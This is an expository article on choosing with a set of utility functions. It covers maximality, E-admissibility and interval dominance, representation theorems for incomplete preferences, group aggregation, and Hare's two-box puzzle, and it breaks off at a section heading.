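# Choosing with a set of utility functions: maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance

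## Sets of values, menus of options and choice functions

In the standard model of decision theory, an agent has a single utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and picks the option with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. This works only if the agent's values settle every comparison, and often they do not. Someone may find neither of two careers better than the other, and an AI system may receive an objective too vague to rank its options. Theorists can describe such incomplete values with a set of utility functions. An option may then be best on one function and worst on another, so the agent needs a different rule for choosing. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance are three such rules. Each divides the available options into those the agent may choose and those it should reject, but they can reject different options.

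### Expected utility with one function

An option is anything the agent can choose: an act, a lottery, a plan or a policy. If an option leads to outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility under a function u is

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* describes a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

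Doubling all three utilities and adding 3 changes the two options' scores to 13 and 11, but the advice stays the same. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant and adding another constant never changes what the theory recommends, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. A utility function therefore has no natural zero or unit.

Changing the values can change the advice, though, even when the outcomes stay in the same order. The entry also tries the values 4, 2 and 8 for encumbered, wet and free. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice reverses. On the original numbers, the middle outcome lies halfway between the worst and the best, but on the new ones it lies only a third of the way up, and the 0.4 chance of a dry walk falls between those two fractions. So only the relative sizes of the gaps matter,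 not the absolute numbers. For the same reason, a 10 on Alice's utility function and a 10 on Bob's have no common meaning without a way to match the scales.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which preferences a single utility function can describe. The condition that matters here is completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rivals to expected utility, lists incomplete preferences among the four main challenges to the theory. (How incomplete preferences yield a set of functions is a matter for representation theorems, which come in the next section.)

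### Where a set of functions comes from

A moral conflict can remain unresolved however much an agent reasons about it. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) imagines Ashraf, who can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone; the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen argues that Ashraf may think the matter through and still conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. Ashraf can still make many other comparisons easily; for example, he would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. Sen calls incompleteness assertive when it is the agent's settled conclusion, as it is here, and tentative when more information or reflection could still complete the ranking. He points out that the agent may have to act before that happens.

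An obvious reply is that Ashraf has one true utility function but doesn't know which it is. He could then give each candidate a probability, average them, and maximise as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls people who think this way epistemicists. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, disagrees, citing Sartre's story of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would be just as hard if the student could forecast perfectly what he would achieve in either place. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, makes a parallel distinction about beliefs. An agent with one unidentified probability function must choose as though that same function lay behind all its choices, while an agent who regards several functions as permissible need not. Averaging is also difficult in practice, because the average of two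 utility functions depends on their units, which the functions themselves don't fix. These points don't refute epistemicism, but they explain why someone might want a theory that works without these probabilities.

If the members of a group have different utility functions and no agreed way to merge them, the group's values also form a set. Leonard Savage discussed cooperative group decisions in these terms in 1954. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues regard his discussion as a precursor of E-admissibility.

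An AI system usually has a set of utility functions because its instructions leave trade-offs open. Wang describes how a self-driving car's planner selects a trajectory by minimising a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible view of how to distribute risk. Each weighting compatible with the instructions gives one utility function, and a designer who does not want to choose among them arbitrarily can keep them all.

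Utility functions are different from objectives. Safety alone is an objective, but a utility function in the sense needed here already trades safety off against everything else. Suppose one option scores 10 on a first objective and 0 on a second, while another scores 0 and 1. Neither beats the other on both objectives. But if the acceptable weights on the first objective run from 0.4 to 0.6, with the remainder on the second, the first option is worth between 4 and 6 and the other between 0.4 and 0.6, so every acceptable weighting favours the first. Wang gives the example of preventing the Holocaust versus having a piece of cake. No one finds this choice hard, but a method that requires improvement on every objective at once cannot rank the two options.

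### Value vectors and dominance

The *value set* U is the set of utility functions that represents the incomplete values of the agent, or of the principal it acts for. A *menu* is the set of options available in one decision. Each option has a *value vector*, which lists its expected utility under each function in U. The expected utility of option x under u is written u(x), so if U contains two functions, u₁ and u₂, the value vector of x is (u₁(x), u₂(x)).

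A menu of six options will serve as the running example.

| Option | Expected utility under u₁ | Expected utility under u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| h | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| d | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| e | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The options could be six policies for allocating donated livers, a case Wang also discusses. Sharing organs over longer distances evens out access between regions but lengthens transport and raises costs. Here u₁ could put most of the weight on deaths and u₂ most of it on regional access. Each entry is already an average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Policy h, for instance, might have a 0.75 chance of a result worth 1 on u₁ and 0 on u₂, and a 0.25 chance of a result worth 0 on u₁ and 0.8 on u₂, which gives (0.75, 0.2). Each function is scaled so that the worst option in the menu scores 0 and the best scores 1.

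On a graph with u₁ on the horizontal axis and u₂ on the vertical axis, a straight line joins f at the bottom right to g at the top left. Option c lies above the line, on the diagonal where u₁ and u₂ are equal. Option h lies just below the line, closer to f than to g, and d is slightly below and to the left of h. Option e is below and to the left of c.

One option *dominates* another when it has higher expected utility under every function in the value set. In symbols, x dominates y if u(x) > u(y) for all u in U. On the graph, x must lie further right and higher up than y. So c dominates e, since 0.6 exceeds both 0.5 and 0.3. Neither c nor h dominates the other, because h has higher expected utility under u₁ and c under u₂. Dominance is among the least controversial ideas in this field. Schervish and colleagues take its counterpart for sets of probabilities as the common starting point of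 the rules they compare, all of which reject any option that another on the menu dominates.

### Choice functions, and what permission means

A single utility function ranks all the options in a menu, which identifies the best ones. A value set may not rank the options this way, so the theory uses a *choice function* C, which takes any menu A and returns a non-empty subset C(A). The agent may choose any option in this subset, called the *permitted set*.

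When C(A) has a single member, the agent should choose it. In *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) interpret a larger set of permitted options to mean only that the agent rejects the options outside it. The model lacks the information to decide among those inside.

Two permitted options therefore need not be equally good, as a small change to the running example shows. Suppose the menu contains only f and g, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a rule permits both. Improving f slightly, to (1.01, 0.01), gives an option that dominates f. If f and g were equally good, the improved option would also be better than g. But g is still far better under u₂, so the improved option and g remain unranked. Philosophers call this the small improvement test. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a choice between careers in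 the military and the priesthood, where a slightly higher army salary does not settle the question.

The agent still has to choose one of the surviving options. Sen recalls Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better. It did not need to know, since either haystack was a reasonable choice and starving was not. Wang finds arbitrary picking appropriate between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but unfitting for the choice facing Sartre's student. Levi allows the agent to choose among the surviving options by a secondary criterion, such as the best worst-case expectation. But he insists that this does not make the chosen option better in expected utility than the others, since the agent has only considered a further feature it cares about.

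### The three rules and their origin

Here are the rules, for an option x in a menu A.

- *Maximality* permits x if no single option in A dominates it.
- *E-admissibility* permits x if at least one function in U gives x the highest expected utility in A, ties included.
- *Interval dominance* rejects x only if its highest expected utility across U is below some other option's lowest.

All three rules were developed in work on a different problem, in which agents cannot put exact probabilities on events. The statistician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval of values. His 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, available as *Rational Decisions* (1992), generalised Abraham Wald's theory of statistical decision functions. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, cites the lecture alongside Isaac Levi's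 work as a source for E-admissibility. Levi named the rule in 1974 and became its most persistent advocate. He traces the term "maximal" to Amartya Sen's 1970 book on social choice, and Sen credits the distinction between maximal and best to the Bourbaki group of mathematicians. Peter Walley adopted maximality in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, that book did most to make "imprecise probability" the usual name for the field. Troffaes cites Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini for interval dominance. The philosophers Frederic Schick and Joshua Gert proposed versions of that rule for values.

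In Troffaes's example of the original setting, a coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, so its expected payoff lies between 1.12 and 2.8. Another option pays 2.35 for certain, which falls inside that range. The bet is better than the sure payment only if the chance of heads exceeds 0.5875, and the agent doesn't have enough information to tell whether it does.

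Expected utility is a sum of products, each a probability times a utility. In the coin problem, the utilities are known and the probabilities range over a set. When values are incomplete, the probabilities are known and the utilities range over a set. Levi's framework allows both to vary together, as do the sets of probability and utility pairs in Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*. The rules depend only on the resulting expected utilities, so their definitions stay the same.

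Probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes their scale, and all payoffs in the coin problem are in the same unit. Nothing similar fixes the scale of utility functions. Maximality and E-admissibility compare options under one function at a time, so rescaling u₂ doesn't affect them. Interval dominance compares one option's value under u₁ with another's value under u₂, so it needs a common scale. A later section covers this problem.

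Throughout, one option dominates another only if every utility function in the set gives it a strictly higher value. For example, c would not dominate an option at (0.6, 0.5), because u₁ gives both 0.6. In the comparable case for probabilities, Walley and Troffaes allow some ties, and discard an option if another does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one.

Menus and value sets are also finite or compact, which for sets of finite lists of numbers means closed and bounded. Otherwise a rule may have nothing to return. Seidenfeld and colleagues give the example of a menu of all amounts from 0 up to but excluding 1, where a larger amount is available whatever the agent picks. A value set missing some of its boundary points also causes problems. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, an option pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and the first state's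 probability can be anything above 0.4, up to 0.75. The option then beats a sure 0.4 under every probability in the set, although the lower limit of its expected utility is 0.4. Closing the set adds the probability 0.4, under which the two options tie.

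## How incomplete preferences yield a set of utility functions

An observer can see or ask how an agent compares options, but cannot observe the agent's value set directly. Representation theorems give conditions on these comparisons under which some set of utility functions reproduces all of them, including the gaps where the agent has no ranking. The options in this section are lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities.

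### The axioms without completeness

Write p ≽ q when the agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q. The agent strictly prefers p, written p ≻ q, if p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not, and it is indifferent if both hold. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- *Transitivity*: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- *Independence*: p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r, for every lottery r and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
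- *Continuity*: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of one utility function. Independence is the main reason the ranking takes this form. If a coin flip gives the agent r on tails whatever it chooses, only the prize on heads should matter. This is plausible because the agent never receives both prizes. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) point out in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that few people's tastes satisfy independence for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar, which are drunk together.

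Some people doubted the completeness axiom from the start, including von Neumann and Morgenstern. Aumann developed the first systematic theory without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He thought that completeness, unlike the other axioms, was hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality.

Dropping completeness means the usual continuity axiom has to change too, because reasonable incomplete preferences can violate it. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) shows this with three prizes. Every utility function in the agent's set gives the worst prize a value of 0 and the best a value of 1, while the middle prize's value varies across the set, taking every value strictly between 0 and 1. All the functions rank best above middle and middle above worst, so the agent has those preferences. The axiom then requires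 that some lottery between the best and worst prizes, with a positive chance of each, be better than the middle prize and that another be worse. But the agent can't rank any such lottery against the middle prize. If the lottery gives a 0.9 chance of the best prize, for example, some functions value the middle prize above 0.9 and others below it.

The replacement is a closure condition. If one sequence of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each member of the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then p ≽ q. With finitely many outcomes and complete preferences, this condition is equivalent to the old axiom.

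The standard theorem is due to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, a working paper that the Journal of Economic Theory published in 2004. The outcomes form a compact metric space, such as any finite set or a closed interval of money amounts. The relation ≽ is reflexive (p ≽ p for every p), transitive, independent and closed if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

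p ≽ q if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u in U.

The agent has no ranking when two functions in U put the lotteries in opposite orders.

The agent's preferences determine a set ⟨U⟩ that contains U, but they don't determine U itself. To form ⟨U⟩, we take all positive multiples of the members of U, add any constants, form all weighted averages of the results, and include the limits of sequences of these averages. Another set V represents the same preferences exactly when ⟨V⟩ = ⟨U⟩.

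### The cone of preferred differences

With finitely many outcomes, the proof takes a few steps. We can write a lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. For two lotteries p and q, the difference p − q is then a list of changes in probability that add up to zero.

Independence implies that the agent's comparison depends only on the direction of this list. Suppose p − q = λ(r − s) for some positive λ, and let α = 1/(1+λ). Rearranging gives αp + (1−α)s = αq + (1−α)r. If p ≽ q, then mixing both lotteries with s gives αp + (1−α)s ≽ αq + (1−α)s. The left side equals αq + (1−α)r, so removing the common share of q from both sides leaves r ≽ s.

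The differences p − q for all pairs with p ≽ q, together with their positive multiples, form a cone. By transitivity and independence, the sum of two members is also a member, so the cone is convex. By continuity, it contains its boundary. If the agent does not find p at least as good as q, then p − q lies outside the cone. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is then a flat surface through the origin such that the whole cone lies on one side, possibly touching the surface, and p − q lies strictly on the other.

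A list of numbers, one per outcome, describes that surface. This list is a utility function u. Multiplying it entry by entry with p − q and adding up the products gives u(p) − u(q). So u is consistent with every comparison the agent makes, and it gives q a higher utility than p. Collecting one such function for each missing comparison gives a set U that reproduces the agent's preferences exactly. If the preferences are complete (and the agent isn't indifferent to everything), the cone fills half the space and one function is enough.

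Shapley and Baucells had already linked incomplete preferences to cones in 1998. Their theorem assumed that the cone had a non-empty interior relative to the space it spans. This always holds with finitely many outcomes but can fail with infinitely many, and Dubra and colleagues objected that it was hard to interpret as a condition on preferences. McCarthy and colleagues replaced it with a weaker condition stated in terms of preferences. It requires a countable list of comparisons such that every difference in value is at most a finite multiple of some difference on the list. They work with mixture spaces, sets whose members can be mixed in any proportion, so their results cover more than lotteries.

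They also found that a continuity axiom that guarantees a set of utility functions in spaces of countable dimension does not guarantee one in spaces of uncountable dimension. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, found a similar divide for lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes. The theorem holds if the prizes come from a countable set but can fail if they come from an uncountable one, which answered a question that Dubra and colleagues had left open. Neither problem arises when the set of outcomes is finite.

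### An example with three outcomes

Let a and b be two careers and c unemployment (this c is unrelated to option c in the earlier table). The agent can't rank the careers, but it makes two judgments:

- b is better than a half chance of a, else c.
- a is better than a half chance of b, else c.

The agent prefers either career for certain to a coin flip between the other career and unemployment. With probabilities listed in the order a, b, c, the preferred differences are (−½, 1, −½) and (1, −½, −½). The cone consists of all their non-negative combinations. Two thirds of the first plus four thirds of the second is (1, 0, −1), the difference between a and c. So the agent is committed to preferring a to unemployment, although neither judgment compares them directly.

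This justifies setting u(c) = 0 and u(a) = 1. Let u(b) = t. The first judgment requires t ≥ 0.5. The second requires 1 ≥ t/2, so t ≤ 2. The value set contains one function for each t from 0.5 to 2. Relative to unemployment, b is worth half as much as a when t = 0.5 and twice as much when t = 2.

More than one set of utility functions can represent the same preferences. In this example, the two functions at t = 0.5 and t = 2 represent the same preferences as the whole interval. For any two lotteries, the difference in expected utility is linear in t, so if it is non-negative at both endpoints, it is non-negative everywhere between them.

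The two sets can still lead to different choices. Consider a menu of a, b and a coin flip between them. If the value set is the whole interval, E-admissibility permits the coin flip, because all three options tie for best at t = 1. If the value set contains only the endpoints, E-admissibility rejects the coin flip, because a is better at t = 0.5 (1 against 0.75) and b is better at t = 2 (2 against 1.5). The theorem concerns pairwise comparisons, so it doesn't determine which set to use. A later section covers the dispute over whether value sets should be convex.

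The average of two utility functions also depends on their units. In the career example, the average of the functions with t = 0.5 and t = 2 is the function with t = 1.25. Halving the second function doesn't change how it ranks options, but it makes a worth 0.5 and b worth 1. The average then gives both careers 0.75, which is equivalent to the function with t = 1. The set of all weighted averages, up to scale, is the same either way, but the agent's preferences don't determine its middle.

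### Ties at the edge of the set

The agent strictly prefers b to a coin flip between a and c, but the utility function at t = 0.5 assigns 0.5 to both. An agent that maximises this function could pick the coin flip when b is available, against its strict preference.

Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, shows that the problem is general. In the representation of Dubra and colleagues, p ≻ q means that p has at least as much expected utility as q under every function and more under at least one, so some functions may give p and q equal expected utility. This matters when one looks for an agent's acceptable choices by maximising one function at a time.

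Aumann's approach avoids such ties. He looked for a single function that gives a strictly higher value to one option than another whenever the agent strictly prefers it, and equal values whenever the agent is indifferent. Maximising such a function never selects an option that the agent ranks below another on the menu. In the example, any t strictly between 0.5 and 2 works. But a single function also ranks the careers or gives them equal values, so it doesn't show that the agent's preferences are incomplete.

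One could instead keep a set but remove the functions that produce ties. The open interval, with t strictly between 0.5 and 2, gives the same weak preferences as the closed one. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) describe a general way to do this when there are finitely many outcomes, by adding a small positive multiple of one of Aumann's functions to each function in the set. For example, adding a tenth of the t = 1 function to the t = 0.5 function makes a worth 1.1 and b worth 0.6, so t rises to about 0.545. Smaller multiples bring t closer to 0.5 without reaching it.

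Removing the endpoints causes the opposite problem, however. Suppose the menu is a disc of lotteries in the triangle of all lotteries over a, b and c. Each function is maximised at a different point on the disc's edge, so the point that is best at t = 0.5 is not best for any t strictly between 0.5 and 2. Removing the endpoints therefore excludes this point, even though the agent prefers no other lottery on the menu to it. This problem does not arise when the menu has flat sides, as it does when it consists of finitely many lotteries and all their mixtures. Aumann proved that if the agent prefers nothing on such a menu to a given lottery, then that lottery maximises some function that never ties two lotteries when the agent prefers one to the other.

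Evren proves that if U in the representation of Dubra and colleagues is compact and all its functions respect the agent's strict preferences, then either the agent's preferences are complete or the agent has no strict preferences.

His own theorem changes the continuity axiom. It requires strict preference to be *open*: if p ≻ q, then every lottery close enough to p is also strictly better than q, and p is strictly better than every lottery close enough to q. Independence must hold for both strict preference and indifference, and at least one strict preference must exist. A further condition makes p and q indifferent if there are lotteries arbitrarily close to p that are better than q, and others that are worse. A reflexive and transitive relation meets these conditions if and only if there is a compact set U, with at least one pair of lotteries that all its functions rank strictly in the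 same order, such that

p ≻ q if and only if u(p) > u(q) for every u in U, and

p and q are indifferent if and only if u(p) = u(q) for every u in U.

Once the functions are scaled to agree on the values of two lotteries, one strictly better than the other, the preferences determine the set, up to taking weighted averages and limits.

In the career example, an agent with open preferences that prefers b to a 0.5 chance of a must also prefer b to some slightly larger chance, perhaps 0.51, so the lowest t in its value set is above 0.5. It has no preference when the chance of a equals the lowest t. For example, if U runs from 0.5 to 2 on Evren's reading, b and the coin flip between a and c are unranked, even though b is better under every function except one, where the two tie.

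Evren concedes that this is a normative disadvantage, but accepts it because the representation is easier to work with. If U is convex and the menu contains all mixtures of its members, the lotteries that no other lottery beats are exactly those that maximise some function in U. Each function then describes a way the agent might choose. He compares the kind of agent Dubra and colleagues describe to a coalition, whose members may block a preference even though none of them is a guide to what the group would choose.

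A theorem by David Schmeidler implies that incomplete preferences can't meet both continuity conditions if they include any strict preference. Dominance as defined earlier matches Evren's strict preference. It is stricter than the version that follows from Dubra and colleagues' theorem, but the two differ only over ties.

### Combining several people's value sets

A group whose members have incomplete values needs its own value set. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if everyone has a single utility function, and society's preferences also fit expected utility and follow unanimous preferences, then society's function is a weighted sum of the individual ones. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) extend this to sets in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*. If society finds p at least as good as q whenever everyone does, then, under a technical condition, each function in society's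 set is a weighted sum of functions, one from each person's set.

This leaves society free to ignore most of the combinations. If everyone has the career preferences above, society could adopt t = 1 alone and call the careers equally good, although no individual thinks so. Kurata and Nakamura rule this out by adding a second principle, that if nobody finds p at least as good as q, society doesn't either. They prove that every combination of individual functions must then appear in society's set as some weighted sum, provided that all the functions rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way. Together, the two principles imply that if everyone has the same value set, society has it too, apart from differences of scale, so in the career example society must keep the whole interval from 0.5 to 2.

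### When beliefs are indeterminate as well

In all these theorems the chances are given. When the agent must also judge how likely events are, the standard framework is Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's. Their options, called horse lotteries, assign a lottery to each state of the world. With complete preferences, and an axiom that makes the ranking of prizes the same in every state, one probability function and one utility function represent the agent's preferences. Without completeness, the natural candidate for representing them is a set of probability/utility pairs.

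Such a set need not be convex. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider two agents who differ in both beliefs and values but rank at least one pair of prizes the same way. The only probability/utility pairs consistent with every strict preference the agents share are the agents' own two, so the set contains no compromise between them.

Numbers that Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, takes from their work can illustrate why. There are three prizes, and two advisers agree that the best is worth 1 and the worst 0. The first adviser thinks the chance of rain is 0.1 and values the middle prize at 0.1. The second puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and the value of the middle prize at 0.4. Now compare two bets:

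- The rain bet gives a 20 per cent chance of the best prize and a 50 per cent chance of the middle one if it rains, and a 4 per cent chance of the best prize if it stays dry.
- The dry bet gives a 50 per cent chance of the middle prize if it stays dry.

Otherwise each bet yields the worst prize.

| Evaluation | Rain bet | Dry bet |
|---|---|---|
| First adviser (0.1, 0.1) | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| Second adviser (0.3, 0.4) | 0.148 | 0.140 |
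| Midpoint of beliefs and of values (0.2, 0.25) | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| Average of the advisers' expected utilities | 0.1045 | 0.0925 |

Both advisers prefer the rain bet, but averaging their beliefs and values separately favours the dry one. Combining the first adviser's beliefs with the second's values favours the dry bet by even more, 0.18 to 0.076. Averaging the two expected utilities preserves the shared preference, but the averaged function values the middle prize at 0.325 if it rains and about 0.231 if it doesn't, so it can't come from a single utility function for prizes. This happens because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and an average of two products is generally not a product of the same form.

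This difficulty does not arise if the probabilities are fixed and only the values vary. Averaging p(s)u₁ and p(s)u₂ gives p(s) times the average of u₁ and u₂, which again corresponds to a probability/utility pair. A convex value set can therefore represent pairwise preferences without causing a problem.

Because sets of pairs can have gaps, Seidenfeld and colleagues couldn't use a separating hyperplane to find them. Instead, they extend the agent's preferences one horse lottery at a time, fixing each lottery's utility at a value the existing preferences allow, until the ranking is complete. The different ways of doing this generate the set. But the method yields only utilities that are *almost* the same in every state. Suppose we add two strict preferences to those the advisers share: the middle prize is better than a 0.1 chance of the best prize and worse than a 0.4 chance. This rules out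 both advisers' pairs, because each makes one of these comparisons a tie. Only the line of averages between them remains. No point on it has a utility that is exactly the same in every state, but the line comes arbitrarily close to the advisers' two pairs, which do.

Nau starts from weak preference, which keeps the sets closed, and assumes finitely many states and prizes. Without completeness, the standard axioms give a convex set of functions whose values for prizes may depend on the state. The axioms guarantee that at least one of these functions is a pair of a probability and a utility that doesn't depend on the state, but not that such pairs account for the whole set. The axiom about states carries a preference between two lotteries from one state to others, but an agent with incomplete preferences may have few such preferences to carry.

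In one of Nau's examples with three states, the standard axioms imply only that a particular bet is worth at least 0.5, although every probability/utility pair consistent with the agent's judgments values it at 0.564 or more. Nau proposes a stronger axiom, under which the agent's preferences are exactly those that all the consistent pairs agree on. Applying this axiom once raises the lower limit to 0.54, and applying it repeatedly moves the limit towards 0.564.

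The same gap appears in recent work on quantum theory. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, replaces the lottery in each state of the world with a possible result of a quantum measurement, and represents incomplete preferences by a set of pairs, each with a probability function and a quantum state. Even if the agent compares results in the same way in every state of the world, the comparison may not be the same in every state under each function in the set, so Duarte has to impose that condition on the functions directly.

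## Maximality and pairwise comparison

Maximality permits every option that no single other option dominates. For a menu A and a value set U, the permitted set is

M(A) = {x in A : no y in A has u(y) > u(x) for every u in U}.

Maximality rejects an option x if some other option y has a higher expected utility under every function in the set, that is, if u(y) − u(x) is positive for every u. A menu of n options requires at most n² − n of these pairwise checks, as Troffaes notes, or 30 for a menu of six.

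We can often stop the comparisons early. If z dominates y and y dominates x, then z also dominates x, so we can drop y as soon as we find z and still reject every dominated option. Dominance also has no cycles, so at least one option in a finite menu survives.

In the running example, only two of the 30 checks lead to a rejection. The table shows them, along with two that don't.

| Comparison | Lead under u₁ | Lead under u₂ | Result |
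|---|---|---|---|
| h over d | 0.05 | 0.1 | reject d |
| c over e | 0.1 | 0.3 | reject e |
| c over h | −0.15 | 0.4 | keep both |
| f over h | 0.25 | −0.2 | keep both |

The permitted set is f, g, c and h. Options f and g each have the highest score under one function, so nothing can dominate them. Three options beat c under u₁, but all of them score far below it under u₂. Only f beats h under u₁, and f scores 0 under u₂. (A random choice between f and g can beat h under both functions, an objection that the next section covers.)

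### Ties

Under the weak version of dominance, often called Pareto dominance, y dominates x if y is better under at least one function and worse under none. Suppose the menu also contained an option k at (0, 0.9). Option g, at (0, 1), ties with k under u₁ and beats it under u₂. Weak dominance therefore rejects k, but strict dominance keeps it because no option beats k under both functions.

Keeping k seems odd, since it has no advantage over g. But if k scores even 0.001 under u₁, both versions keep it. The version that fits an agent depends on which continuity axiom its preferences satisfy.

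Walley's own definition of maximality, for sets of probabilities, rejects an option if another has higher expected utility under every probability function, or if another yields at least as much utility in every state and more in some state. Troffaes first removes the options rejected by the second condition and then applies the first to the rest. He shows that this gives the same result as Walley's definition when the menu is compact.

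### Averages and changes of scale

Adding weighted averages of the functions to the value set makes no difference to maximality. If v = wu₁ + (1−w)u₂, with w between 0 and 1, then

v(y) − v(x) = w[u₁(y) − u₁(x)] + (1−w)[u₂(y) − u₂(x)].

If both leads on the right are positive, so is the one on the left. Option h leads d by 0.05 under one function and 0.1 under the other, so its lead under any weighted average is between 0.05 and 0.1. Adding the averages can't create new rejections, because the larger set still contains u₁ and u₂. The same argument works for any number of functions, so replacing U by its convex hull (the set of all weighted averages of its members) leaves the permitted set unchanged. This is why the two endpoints were enough in the career example.

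Rescaling a utility function makes no difference either, because replacing u by au + b, where a > 0, multiplies every lead under u by a and so does not change its sign.

The drawback is that maximality ignores the size of any advantage. If the menu contains only c, at (0.6, 0.6), and an option at (0.601, 0), maximality permits both.

### Sen's and Walley's reasons for the rule

Sen distinguishes a maximal option, which has no better alternative, from an optimal one, which is at least as good as every alternative. No option in the running example is optimal, since each scores lower than some other option under at least one function. An agent that insisted on an optimal option would have nothing to choose. It also cannot always wait for a fuller ranking, a problem that Sen (1997) calls "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*.

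He advises choosing an option with "no identifiably better alternative". On this view, rejecting an option requires naming a better one. An agent can reject d by naming h, but it can't name any single option that is better than h.

Sen's political example is the abolition of slavery. He imagines that Adam Smith would have given markets a larger role afterwards than Mary Wollstonecraft would have liked. But both thought abolition better than slavery, so they could reject slavery without agreeing on the ideal society.

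According to Schervish and colleagues, Walley appears to endorse maximality. As Troffaes explains Walley's idea, an agent strictly prefers one option to another if it would pay a positive price to swap the second for the first. In Troffaes's coin example, where the chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7, one option pays 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails. Its expected payoff is at most 2.3, so an agent holding it should pay any price below 0.05 to swap it for a sure 2.35, whatever the true chance of heads. Utility functions with different units don't give a single price like this, but the swap must still be an improvement under every function.

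### Hare's two boxes

A value vector already averages over chance, and a puzzle in the philosopher Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) challenges that step. It concerns an agent with no preference between two prizes, even when one comes with a small bonus. Let the prizes be a guitar, worth 1 under u₁ and 0 under u₂, and a camera, worth 0 under u₁ and 1 under u₂. A dollar adds 0.01 under both functions.

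Someone tosses a fair coin to decide how to place two prizes in two opaque boxes, one in each, and puts a dollar in the right-hand box. The agent knows where the dollar is but not which prize is in which box, and can take one box.

| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | guitar (1, 0) | camera and dollar (0.01, 1.01) |
| Tails | camera (0, 1) | guitar and dollar (1.01, 0.01) |
| Expected utility | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.51, 0.51) |

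If the coin landed heads, the left box is better by 0.99 under u₁ and the right box is better by 1.01 under u₂. If it landed tails, the right box is better under u₁ and the left under u₂. So the agent knows in advance that neither box has determinately better contents. But under u₁ the right box is worse by 0.99 on heads and better by 1.01 on tails, so it is better by 0.01 on average, and the same average holds under u₂. The right box therefore dominates the left, and under maximality the agent must take it.

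Other utilities give the same result. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, supposes that a function values the two prizes at x and y, and that the bonus adds r to one and s to the other. The right box's expected utility is then higher by (r + s)/2, which is positive whatever x and y are. E-admissibility rejects the left box too, since no function makes it best.

The odds matter, however. If the guitar is in the left box with probability p, the right box has the higher expected utility under u₁ only when p is below 0.505, and under u₂ only when p is above 0.495. If p is outside the range from 0.495 to 0.505, the agent may take either box.

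*Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield, 2014) sets out Hare's arguments for both answers. An agent who looked inside the boxes would have no preference between them, so perhaps it may take either one now. On the other hand, the dollar is a reason to take the right box, and the agent knows of no comparable reason to take the left. Hare also describes a game with one box, which contains one of the prizes, chosen by a coin toss. The agent can take the box with or without a dollar, and should obviously take the dollar. The chances of each outcome are the same as in the two-box game.

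Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism, which permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under some coherent completion of the agent's preferences. This is E-admissibility with one utility function for each completion.

### The case for permitting either box

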